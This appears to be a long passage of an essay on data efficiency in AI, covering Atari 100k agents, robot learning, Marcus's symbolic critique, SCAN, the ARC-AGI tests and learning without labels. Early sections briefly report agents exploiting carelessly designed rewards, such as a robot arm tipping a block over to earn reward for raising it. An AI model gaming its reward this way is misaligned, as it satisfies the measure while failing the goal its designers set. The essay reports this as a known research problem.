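Alex Irpan, a Google researcher who worked on robots, made a similar complaint in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). By then an improved DQN called Rainbow needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, before its median score over 57 Atari games matched a person's. Most people pick up such a game in a few minutes. Irpan also complained that agents exploited carelessly designed rewards and were good only at the exact game they had practised. He quoted a joke that reinforcement learning was the one area of machine learning where it was "socially acceptable to train on the test set". When he trained ten agents with identical settings to balance a simulated pendulum, three failed through bad luck alone.

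He accepted that inefficiency matters little where experience is easy to generate, and OpenAI soon demonstrated this on a large scale. Its system OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, learned by playing against itself. According to *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), a person would need tens of thousands of years to play as much. Many copies of a game can run at once, day and night, so getting that much practice was mainly a matter of compute.

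Irpan's list of plausible futures turned out to be a good guide. He expected faster hardware to help, but doubted that it would fix everything. He thought self-supervised learning might give agents more to learn from. Agents might also learn a model of their surroundings and practise inside it, though he considered it usually too hard to learn such a model from images. Another possibility he saw was to use reinforcement learning only to refine a system that had already learned in some other way.

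### Two hours per game

Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, took up the idea of learning a model, and began with the same question as Lake: how do people learn these games so quickly? Their test, now called Atari 100k, gives an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so this comes to 111 minutes of play, about as much practice as the professional had. Researchers usually report the result as

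(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

so that 0% is random play and 100% is the professional.

The SimPLe agent plays a little, then trains a network to predict the next frame and the reward from the last four frames and the chosen action. It then practises inside that network as if it were the game, and repeats the whole cycle 15 times. Because prediction errors accumulate, each simulated game typically lasts only 50 steps before restarting from a situation in the real game. SimPLe practises for a total of 15.2 million simulated steps, about 150 for every real one.

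SimPLe beat the best methods of the day in most games, but its median score was only 14% of the human level. Other researchers then tuned Rainbow's settings for short training, and this version beat SimPLe in 13 of the 26 games and lost the other 13. Kaiser and colleagues reported this themselves. Some of SimPLe's apparent advantage had come from comparing it with a method that nobody had tuned for so little data.

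EfficientZero was a much bigger step. Ye, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), building on DeepMind's MuZero, which learns an internal model of a game and uses it to search ahead through possible moves. With two hours of play, MuZero reached a median human-normalized score of 23%. Ye and colleagues thought it had too little to learn from, since a reward is a single number and is often zero. They therefore trained the network to predict the internal description it would compute from the real next screen. This gave it hundreds of numbers to learn from at each move, without any labels.

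EfficientZero also makes two smaller changes. It predicts the total points over the next several moves instead of the moment when each point arrives. In Pong, it is easy to see that a player will miss the ball but hard to name the frame on which the point is lost. EfficientZero also re-estimates the value of old moves with the current network, because the early recordings come from a worse player. The full system had a median of 109%. Removing the self-supervised prediction lowered the median to 34%, while removing the other two changes one at a time lowered it to 55% and 84%. DQN had needed 500 times as much play for a similar result.

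### A larger network, and what came with it

BBF, the agent in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, has no model to search through. Schwarzer and colleagues replaced DQN's small network of three image-processing layers with one of 15 layers and made each layer four times as wide. BBF's interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all runs, was slightly higher than EfficientZero's (105% against 102%), and BBF needed far less computing hardware.

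| Agent, after two hours per game | Median, 26 games (%) | Mean, 26 games (%) | Frostbite (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| SimPLe | 14 | 44 | 255 |
| Retuned Rainbow | 20 | 26 | 232 |
| MuZero | 23 | 56 | 255 |
| EfficientZero | 109 | 194 | 296 |
| BBF | 92 | 225 | 2,385 |
| Professional player | 100 | 100 | 4,335 |

It would be easy to read this as a victory for scale. But when the researchers enlarged the network of SR-SPR, the agent on which they had built BBF, its performance collapsed. The larger networks fitted their training targets better and played worse. BBF could use a larger network only because of several other changes, some of which it inherited from SR-SPR:

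- It makes eight training updates per action, whereas DQN makes one for every four actions, so it reuses each experience far more.
- At regular intervals it resets the last layers to random values and moves the earlier ones halfway towards random values, which stops the network from clinging to its first experiences.
- It shrinks the weights slightly throughout training, which also discourages memorising.
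- After each reset it first learns from the rewards of ten moves at a time, then gradually reduces this to three, while giving distant rewards more weight.
- It predicts its own future internal states, much as EfficientZero does.

Schwarzer and colleagues then tested the design on 29 Atari games that they had not used to develop it. These games were harder, but the changes still helped.

*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) enlarged BBF from about 39 million parameters to 210 million, and its interquartile mean fell from 84% to 72%. (These BBF scores are lower than usual because the paper used only two updates per action to save compute.) Using the extra parameters for five separate networks and averaging their estimates raised the score to 96%, but took about eight times the compute. Making more updates per action, which reuses old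 experience more heavily, does not always help either. Among the four games examined in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), more updates kept helping in Bank Heist but hurt performance in Breakout.

The most likely reason is that Atari 100k fixes the amount of data. GPT-3 had enough training text to make a very large network useful. An agent limited to 100,000 moves can use a larger network and train on the same moves repeatedly, but it can't collect more, and beyond some size the network mostly memorises them.

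### High scores and flexible play

Two years after Irpan's essay, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan raised, and that agents could now generalise to situations they had never seen. This was too optimistic for Atari. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on altered versions of their games, most of them easier than the originals. In the altered Frostbite, for example, the ice blocks stood still in a line. The agents had trained on 200 million frames, yet every type of agent did markedly worse on the altered games overall. The 128 human participants adapted far better, after 10 to 15 minutes of practice and a test on the original game.

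In Pong, for example, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, and agents had learned to watch the paddle, so their play suffered when the opponent behaved differently. Agents that work with a list of objects instead of raw pixels lost the least performance, about 20%, which supports the case for built-in structure. But IMPALA, a pixel-based agent with a more elaborate network, still averaged above the human level on the altered games. Lake and colleagues predicted this kind of brittleness in 2016, and their prediction still largely held nine years later.

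Their choice of Frostbite has also held up well. EfficientZero beat the professional in 14 of the 26 games but hardly improved on random play in Frostbite. In a comparison in *Simulus* (2025), six agents that learn a model of the game scored between 241 and 1,476 points in Frostbite. BBF, which has no model to plan with, scored higher than all six. These models predict the next screen, or a compressed version of it, and evidently don't capture the goals and dangers that a person learns in five minutes.

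### Robots

Researchers can run a thousand copies of Pong at once, but a robot arm moves in real time, wears out, and needs someone to reset the objects it moves. Irpan pointed out how quickly the practice time multiplies, because researchers have to repeat each experiment to average out luck, and do so for every setting they try. If a real arm takes ten actions a second and needs a million of them, it must move continuously for 28 hours. Five repetitions take almost six days, and trying 20 settings takes nearly four months. In the standard tests of 2018, simulated robots needed between 100,000 and 10 million steps, even though the software usually gave them the position and speed of each joint.

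Rewards are also harder to obtain in a kitchen than in a game, which has a built-in score. In one project that Irpan described, researchers wanted a robot arm to lift a red block and stack it, so they rewarded it for raising the block's underside, and it learned to tip the block over. Ye and colleagues tried EfficientZero on three simple simulated control tasks, where it did about as well as a program that received exact positions instead of images. But EfficientZero can only choose from a short list of actions, so they had to limit each movement to five possible values and use tasks with few moving parts.

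Robot researchers have since turned to web data, which had worked well for language models. They take a model already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on recordings of robots, many of them operated by people. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) represented movements as tokens, so the model could output them the same way it output text. It could respond to words and handle objects that were missing from the robot recordings, but it did not learn new kinds of movement from the web. By 2025, the company's Gemini Robotics could learn some short tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations, and a model from the start-up Physical Intelligence could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes where it had not trained, though not reliably.

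This is close to Irpan's idea of a system that has mostly learned in some other way before it practises. In the earlier calculation's terms, the web supplies much of N, the data for general training, and k, the number of examples for each new task, can be small. But the web contains few records of forces and joint angles, so the movement data in N still has to come from robots, which can collect it only as fast as they move.

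The thesis therefore held up better here than it did for written characters. With practice capped at two hours per game, researchers found ways for agents to learn more from each move, and the median score rose from 14% to 109% of the human level between 2019 and 2021. They used general methods, mainly self-supervised prediction and heavy reuse of experience, and later larger networks too. They did not build in the grasp of physics and of other people's goals that Lake and colleagues recommended, which may be one reason the agents are still brittle. The thesis was a worse guide to where AI would advance fastest. Levermore (2023) judged that game playing and robotics had progressed more slowly than experts predicted in 2016, and text generation and coding more quickly.

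## Symbolic reasoning and new combinations of known words

Agents that had mastered Pong played worse when the opponent's paddle behaved differently. Gary Marcus regarded such brittleness as the typical weakness of neural networks. He proposed giving them symbols, meaning explicit variables and rules that work for any value, as in algebra. He argued that a learner with symbols could also generalise from a few examples, so he saw the need for structure and the need for less data as closely linked.

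### Marcus's argument

*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) lists the ten weaknesses of deep learning that Marcus described in *Deep Learning* (2018), most of them qualified with "thus far". According to Marcus, networks need a lot of data and transfer what they learn poorly, even to situations that differ only slightly from their training. They also have no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as a clause within a clause, and cannot tell causes from correlations.

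Marcus was less cautious in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), in which he gave OpenAI's GPT-2 short texts to continue. In one, the narrator had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, and GPT-2 placed the clothes "at my mom's house". In another, six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, and GPT-2 put the total at seventeen. Each answer was of the right kind, a place or a number, but wrong. Marcus concluded that GPT-2 had no internal model of the situation to update. He thought larger datasets and better designs would have some value, but that systems without detailed internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2".

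In another of his examples, a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, learns to copy binary numbers but trains only on even ones, so that 0010 gives 0010 and 1000 gives 1000. A person sees the rule and copies 1111 as 1111, but the network typically outputs 1110. Each output digit has its own weights, and the last digit was 0 in every training example, so its weights never learned to produce anything else. This failure does not establish a need for symbols. A network that applied the same weights at every position would treat the last digit like the others, and it would still contain no explicit variables.

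Marcus proposed a hybrid of neural networks and classical AI, with a large store of abstract and causal knowledge, a way to reason with it, and models of the situation that the system updates as things change. He was responding to Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, who had written that general methods using ever more computation always work best in the end. Marcus argued that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, were closed-ended, unlike common sense.

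OpenAI released GPT-3 three months later. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis collected similar blunders from it for MIT Technology Review, and in 2022 Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus. These collections were fair evidence about the models he tested but much weaker evidence about the next model, on which the forecast depended.

### The SCAN test

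Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni tested part of the complaint in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017, formally published in 2018). Their experiment measured compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. It used SCAN, a miniature language of about 20,900 commands that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. "Jump twice and run" becomes JUMP JUMP RUN, and "look around right" means turning right and looking, four times in a row.

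Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, the usual choice for machine translation at the time, and split the commands between training and testing in several ways. When the split was random, the networks got almost everything right. When the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 or more, the best network got about 21% right. In the best-known test, the training set included "jump" by itself and other verbs in every kind of combination, such as "run twice", and the test set consisted of combinations with "jump". The original networks got about 1% of these right. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports a later average of 12.5%.

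The cause lay in how a network represents words. It stores each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar places end up with similar lists. "Run" and "look" occur in the same combinations, so what the network learns about one carries over to the other. A verb that occurs only by itself gets a list unlike theirs, so what the network has learned about them does not carry over to it. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Baroni, Lake and a colleague therefore used only words that the network had already practised in many combinations and asked for new arrangements such as "jump around right", but the networks still failed. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks, a design developed mainly for images, did better on SCAN, but their errors followed no pattern, so they had not fully mastered any of the rules either.

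*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. An action in the output depends little on the actions before it, so a network can do well with a simple word-by-word translation. If anything, this makes the networks' failures look worse, but it also makes a high score on SCAN weaker evidence of generalization than it seemed.

A person who learns a new adjective, "daxy", can immediately use it in any sentence. Lake and Baroni thought that neural networks' inability to do this was "likely contributing to their striking need for very large training sets". If so, enabling networks to combine words this way would also reduce their need for data.

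### A hybrid on coloured blocks

In 2019, Jiayuan Mao, Joshua Tenenbaum and three colleagues introduced the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, one of the most successful hybrids of the period. They tested it on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders with questions such as how many objects are to the left of the red cube.

The system uses one neural network to find the objects in the picture and describe each by a list of numbers. A second network translates the question into a short program, such as one that picks out the red cube, finds the things to its left and counts them. An executor then runs the program step by step. A concept such as "red" is also a list of numbers, and the executor compares it with each object's list to estimate how likely that object is to be red. Because the executor works with probabilities, backpropagation can correct the concepts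 after a wrong answer. The second network learns by trial and error which programs lead to right answers. Nobody has to label the objects or write the correct programs.

With all the training images, the system and the best purely neural systems each answered about 99% of the questions correctly. With a tenth of the images, the system still got 98.9%, while the neural systems dropped below 70%, as the data-efficiency thesis predicted. But its designers had written the list of permitted operations for CLEVR's questions, just as Lake had supplied the pen strokes for written characters. On questions about real photographs, the system did no better than ordinary networks.

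### What happened to SCAN

In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google reported in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a general language model could solve SCAN. They used code-davinci-002, a relative of GPT-3 that had also trained on computer code, and did not change its weights. They showed it how to break a command into simpler ones, so that "jump around left twice" becomes "jump left", "jump around left" and then the whole command. The model then translated the pieces in order, with its earlier answers in the prompt. With 14 worked examples, it got at least 99% right on every version of the test, including the one with longer commands, while specialised systems had trained on more than 15,000 examples.

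A model of this kind may well have encountered SCAN on the web, but that is unlikely to explain the result, because the same model got only about 16% right when Zhou's team prompted it to reason step by step without first splitting the command. Most of the success came from the examples, and people supplied the strategy of breaking commands into parts. The result disproved the idea that a neural network cannot apply compositional rules to new cases, but it left open whether a network would look for such rules unprompted.

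In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained a small, standard transformer on a long series of practice problems in which words kept changing their meanings. For each problem, the network had to infer the meanings from a few examples and then combine the words. Its error rate was 0.22% or lower on SCAN's "jump" test and two similar ones, but it got all of SCAN's longer commands wrong. In a separate task with invented words, people gave the systematic answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%.

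In effect, the two people who had made the original claim revised it. A plain network with no built-in symbols can learn to combine words systematically if its training rewards doing so, but ordinary training on one small dataset does not. Their hope that better composition would reduce the need for data was partly backwards, because Zhou's model learned to follow compositional rules from an enormous amount of general text and code.

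### Chollet's measure of intelligence

François Chollet, whose tweet Greco and colleagues had cited as evidence that progress was flattening, thought that researchers were measuring the wrong thing. A program can become superhuman at Go through unlimited practice or hand-written knowledge, and its skill then shows little about its intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average over many tasks of

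generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The difficulty is high when a task differs greatly from anything the system has encountered. Priors are what its designers built in, and experience is what it has practised. The full formula also weights tasks by importance and includes the level of skill reached. Under this definition, built-in knowledge of pens lowers the score of Lake's character program, and training on billions of words lowers GPT-3's score to the extent that those words bear on the task.

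Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now ARC-AGI-1), is meant to limit how much a solver can rely on prior knowledge and experience. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object and basic geometry.

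*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), published by the foundation Chollet co-founded, recounts the test's history. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a symbolic method, a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Most entrants used that style for the next three years. Large language models did worse. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) reposted, Chollet noted that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and that GPT-4o, after four years of larger models and more data, scored only 5% in 2024. Language models that answer without extended reasoning still did poorly on the test in March 2026, so the doubters were right on this point.

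### Models trained to reason

Researchers found in 2022 that language models solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. OpenAI then trained models to do this at length. The models attempt many problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforcement learning strengthens the kinds of reasoning that lead to right answers. In 2018, Irpan had listed this route among the futures he considered plausible.

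In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model of this type, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* puts the cost of the lower-compute setting at $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. Chollet wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that o3 was in effect doing "deep learning-guided program search". Its "programs" are descriptions in ordinary language of the steps that solve a puzzle, and the network proposes which ones to try. The 2020 winner had also searched through programs, but only ones built from hand-written operations. Both sides could find support in o3, since it searched for rules, as symbolic AI does, but had learned from data how to search.

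In March 2025 the foundation replaced the puzzles with ARC-AGI-2, in which each puzzle combines several rules and takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for the older kind. The best entry in that year's contest, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), scored 24% with a small network trained on artificial puzzles and then further on each new one. Commercial models overtook it within months. ARC Prize put Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at 37.6% in December 2025, and in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) reached 72.9% by having models propose many solutions and judge one another's reasoning. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

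On December 4 the foundation released the results of the 2026 contest, in which programs had to run offline. Four teams scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and the winner scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one highly ranked entry, in which an open-source language model writes a program for each puzzle, runs it, and revises the result. Frieder attributes the entry's performance to many design choices together rather than to any single component.

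The foundation itself has doubts about whether scores on the first two versions are a sign of intelligence in Chollet's sense. It suspects that companies have trained their models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of artificially generated puzzles, which would raise the "experience" in his formula. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's own code for colours (3 for green) in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test.

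*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Nicky Case and Nora Danger, presents AlexNot, a program that uses no neural network and searches for the shortest set of rules that fits a puzzle. It solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the winning network of 2025, it scored 31.5%, more than either scored alone. These results are good evidence that symbolic search is cheap and finds solutions that a small network misses. However, 31.5% is still far below 95.8%, and Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

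### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a few controls, and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The foundation scores players on how few actions they need, since each action is a piece of experience. According to *Schema* (2026), the penalty for using more actions than a typical person is quadratic, so an agent that needs twice as many gets a quarter of the credit for that level. People could finish every game, but the best AI systems scored below 1% at launch.

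GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. OpenAI thought this was too low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, and found that ARC Prize's software discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the reasoning was kept and old material was summarised once it grew too long. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup so that comparisons between companies are fair. It now publishes results with and without the reasoning kept. In its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scores 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% when it can keep its reasoning. With the reasoning kept, it scored 96.7% even at the setting with the least deliberation per move.

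At its highest setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra kept notes on each game in a shorthand it had made up, recording coordinates, rules and planned sequences of moves. The foundation calls these notes "compact symbolic world models". Marcus had asked for almost exactly that in 2020. But nobody had built the notation into the network, and Astra could not run code in this test, so it manipulated the symbols by producing text.

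*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the 7.8% score, reached 95.35% this way, though on the public games, which are easier to study, and with a second attempt at any game that went badly. The explicit symbolic model helped Sol a great deal, but two months later Astra did as well without one.

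The table lists the published costs. The costs for GPT-6 Astra are the total bill divided by the 55 games in the foundation's unpublished test set.

| System | Test | Score (%) | Cost per puzzle or game |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, cheaper setting | ARC-AGI-1, public puzzles | 82.8 | about $17 |
| AlexNot (no neural network) | ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | 13.3 | $0.000035 |
| Contest winner, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0 | $0.20 |
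| Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6 | $2.20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 54.2 | $15.72 |
| Land's system | ARC-AGI-2 | 72.9 | $38.99 |
| Panel of people | ARC-AGI-2 | 100 | $17 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7 | about $475 |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning kept | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9 | about $342 |
| People | ARC-AGI-3 | 100 | about $18 |

The human cost figures are payments to participants, and the ARC-AGI-2 panel's 100% means that at least two of about 400 people solved each puzzle. Even so, Astra needed less experience than a person and cost nearly twenty times as much. The expense does not matter under Chollet's definition, because his formula leaves out compute. The formula includes relevant training, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra had.

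### Proofs that a computer can check

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that its models had found, along with a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables so that the value of either one fixes the value of the other. Subhash Khot proposed in 2002 that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from those in which hardly any can, which means in practice that no fast method is likely to exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in his blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, considered the proof's construction completely new.

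Lean is symbolic AI of the old kind. A proof in Lean is code, and a small program checks by fixed rules that each step follows from the earlier ones. The program contains no neural network and learns nothing. People still have to confirm that the theorem as written in Lean is the one they wanted to prove.

Advocates of scaling can point out that Lean has existed since 2013 without producing new constructions, and that the change came in the networks. Earlier systems relied on Lean more heavily. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, trained by searching for proofs in Lean, and people translated the problems into Lean for it. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores with general language models that wrote their proofs in prose. In OpenAI's account of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem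 about how sharply waves can focus, its models found the proof on October 18, 2026, and the Lean version followed the next day. On this reading, Lean checks the mathematics, which comes from a large network that learned from data.

The neuro-symbolic case starts from reliability. If each step of a proof is right with probability p, and errors are independent, a proof of n steps is right with probability

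pⁿ

If a model gets each step of a proof right with probability 0.99, and errors are independent, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is about 0.00004. With a checker, the model can retry each faulty step until it passes, and the same error rate becomes harmless. Errors in real proofs are not independent, and models catch many of their own, but the calculation shows why an exact checker helps so much even when a model is very good. Symbols probably matter in training too, because reinforcement learning needs a way to grade answers, and for code and mathematics the grader is usually a program. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, today's reasoning models can automate a field only if the underlying model knows it well and the field provides exact feedback. Marcus made a related argument in a 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, where he counted models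 that use a code interpreter as the kind of hybrid he had long recommended.

He has a point about the tools. But if any network that can run a program counts as neuro-symbolic, it is hard to say what would have proved the idea wrong. In 2020 he had asked for more than that. He wanted researchers to focus on explicit knowledge and internal models, and he expected systems without them to stay unreliable. The laboratories instead trained large general networks further and connected them to existing symbolic tools. Sutton's position was a much better forecast of where the ability would come from.

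Two experiments would help decide between the readings. A laboratory could give the same model a set of open problems with and without access to Lean, and count the proofs it finds. It could also train two copies of a model to reason, one with exact checkers and one with only another model's opinion of its answers. If the copies did about equally well, the checkers would be convenient but not essential. If the copy without checkers fell far behind, symbolic feedback would explain much of the model's reasoning ability, even though the finished network contains no symbolic part.

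The readings also imply different forecasts for tasks whose answers no program can check, such as interpreting a news story, one of Marcus's examples of an open-ended problem. The scaling reading implies that skill at long reasoning will carry over to these tasks. On the neuro-symbolic reading, progress on them should lag well behind progress in mathematics and code until someone finds a substitute for the checking program.

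## Learning without labels

No program can grade a machine's answers on most of what people know, so in the 2010s people usually labelled the data instead. Many leading researchers hoped that machines would learn without these labels. Of the four claims in the data-efficiency thesis, this one came closest to being right.

### LeCun's cake

Yann LeCun made the best-known version of the claim in a December 2016 keynote at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), he compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry.

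The proportions came from an estimate of how much information a machine has to predict in each kind of learning. LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, estimated that a machine predicts only a few bits once in a while in reinforcement learning, where it predicts just a reward. In supervised learning, it predicts between 10 and 10,000 bits per example. Naming one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. Predicting the next frames of a video involves millions of bits, though LeCun warned that these bits are unreliable.

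A large network needs a lot to predict, because training has to set the value of every parameter. With too little, most of them stay undetermined. LeCun quoted a calculation Hinton made in 2014. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds, so learning has to set about 10⁵ connections per second. Only the senses supply information that fast. All the labels in ImageNet, at 10 bits for each of 1.2 million pictures, contain about 12 million bits.

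LeCun concluded that the more a machine has to predict, the larger it can be. That is an argument for large networks and a lot of raw data, and it fits badly with the idea that AI would advance by needing less data. But when Martin Ford asked him in the Packt Publishing interviews whether China's population would give it an advantage, LeCun answered that scientific progress did not depend at the time on data being widely available.

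The abstract of LeCun's NIPS keynote, *Predictive Learning*, lists images, videos and text as data to learn from, and says the main difficulty is that the world is only partly predictable. If a ball might roll left or right, a network that minimises its average error will draw a faint ball on both sides. LeCun hoped to solve this with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces an image and a second tries to tell it from a real one. The first network then does better by producing one plausible future than by blurring several together. He called the method "extremely promising", but admitted that video prediction was far from solved.

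### Hinton and starting again

In September 2017 Hinton appeared to want a more radical change. Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017) quotes an Axios report in which he said of backpropagation, "My view is throw it all away and start again." He added that the future depended on some graduate student who was deeply suspicious of everything Hinton had said. An article from Worcester Polytechnic Institute described this as a call for the whole industry to start over.

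Hinton told Ford the following year that the report had left out the context. He said he had been talking about how the brain learns, and meant that if the brain uses a method other than backpropagation, that method would be worth trying in machines. Giving up backpropagation, he said, "would be crazy". This doesn't explain his statement, also in the Axios report, that substantial progress would probably require entirely new methods. Even so, the remark is poor evidence that he expected existing methods to fail, and the systems that soon succeeded at learning without labels all used backpropagation.

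### Disentangled representations

Many researchers expected a network trained on raw data to discover the separate causes behind that data. Given pictures of a coloured shape, it would learn one number for the shape's size, another for its position and another for its colour. They called such a description disentangled. A system that later had to sort the shapes by size could use the size number directly, so it should need few labelled examples.

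Most attempts used a variational autoencoder. One half of this network compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, and the other half learns to rebuild the picture from the list. Researchers added various penalties to make the numbers vary more independently of one another.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, first proved that this cannot work in general. A simple case shows why. Suppose the size *a* and the brightness *b* of a shape vary independently, each following the same bell curve around zero. Now define

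u = (a + b) / √2  v = (a − b) / √2

These two numbers also vary independently and follow the same bell curve, and anyone who knows them can work out *a* and *b* and draw exactly the same pictures. But changing only the size changes both *u* and *v*, so they are thoroughly entangled. No number of unlabelled pictures can reveal which pair is the real one. The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors with a smooth enough distribution, and shows that each set has infinitely many scrambled versions. To favour the right version, a model needs built-in assumptions that happen to suit the data.

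Real pictures might still suit the assumptions in existing methods, so Locatello and his colleagues tested six methods on seven sets of simple images. They ran each method at six strengths of its penalty and from 50 random starting points, training 12,600 networks in total. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how disentangled the results were. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest. The researchers also could not pick out the good networks without labels. When they took the settings that had worked best on one set of images and used them on another, the result matched or beat a randomly chosen network 59% of the time, barely better than chance.

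More disentangled networks were not reliably more data-efficient either. The researchers measured data efficiency for each network by dividing the accuracy of a classifier trained on 100 labelled examples by its accuracy with 10,000. Locatello and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence is weaker than the rest, because few of their networks were well disentangled. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reached the same conclusions and added that the measures of disentanglement did not always agree.

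The theorem supports Lake and Marcus on one point, since it shows that learning always depends on some built-in assumption. But it concerns only whether a network can recover the true causes and represent each with a single number. A network may learn something useful from unlabelled data without doing that.

### The sentiment neuron

In April 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI published *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They had trained a recurrent network without labels to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, a total of 38 billion bytes of text. The network had about one parameter per review and took a month to train on four graphics processors.

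They then trained a simple classifier on the network's internal values to decide whether sentences from film reviews were favourable. With about a dozen labelled examples, the classifier matched established systems trained on the full set of several thousand. With a few hundred it beat every earlier result, and with the full set it reached 91.8%. The previous best, a combination of 30 models, had reached 90.2%.

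The classifier relied heavily on one of the network's 4,096 units. On another set of film reviews, that unit alone gave 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all the units together. The network wrote favourable reviews when the researchers fixed the unit at a positive value, and mostly complaints when they fixed it at a negative value. Nobody had designed a penalty to separate sentiment from everything else. Presumably the unit arose because a review's next words are easier to predict if the network represents whether the customer is pleased. Locatello's result still applies, because the researchers needed labelled reviews to identify the unit.

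On reviews of restaurants and other businesses, the network's accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and rose by little more than one percentage point when the researchers added thousands of times as many. The network was also poor at judging whether two sentences like "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" had similar meanings. It had trained only on product reviews, so the obvious next step was to train on a wider range of text.

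### The Transformer

The next step also needed a better network. A recurrent network processes text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, so it cannot start on the hundredth token until it has finished the first 99. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the Transformer, which removes this dependence.

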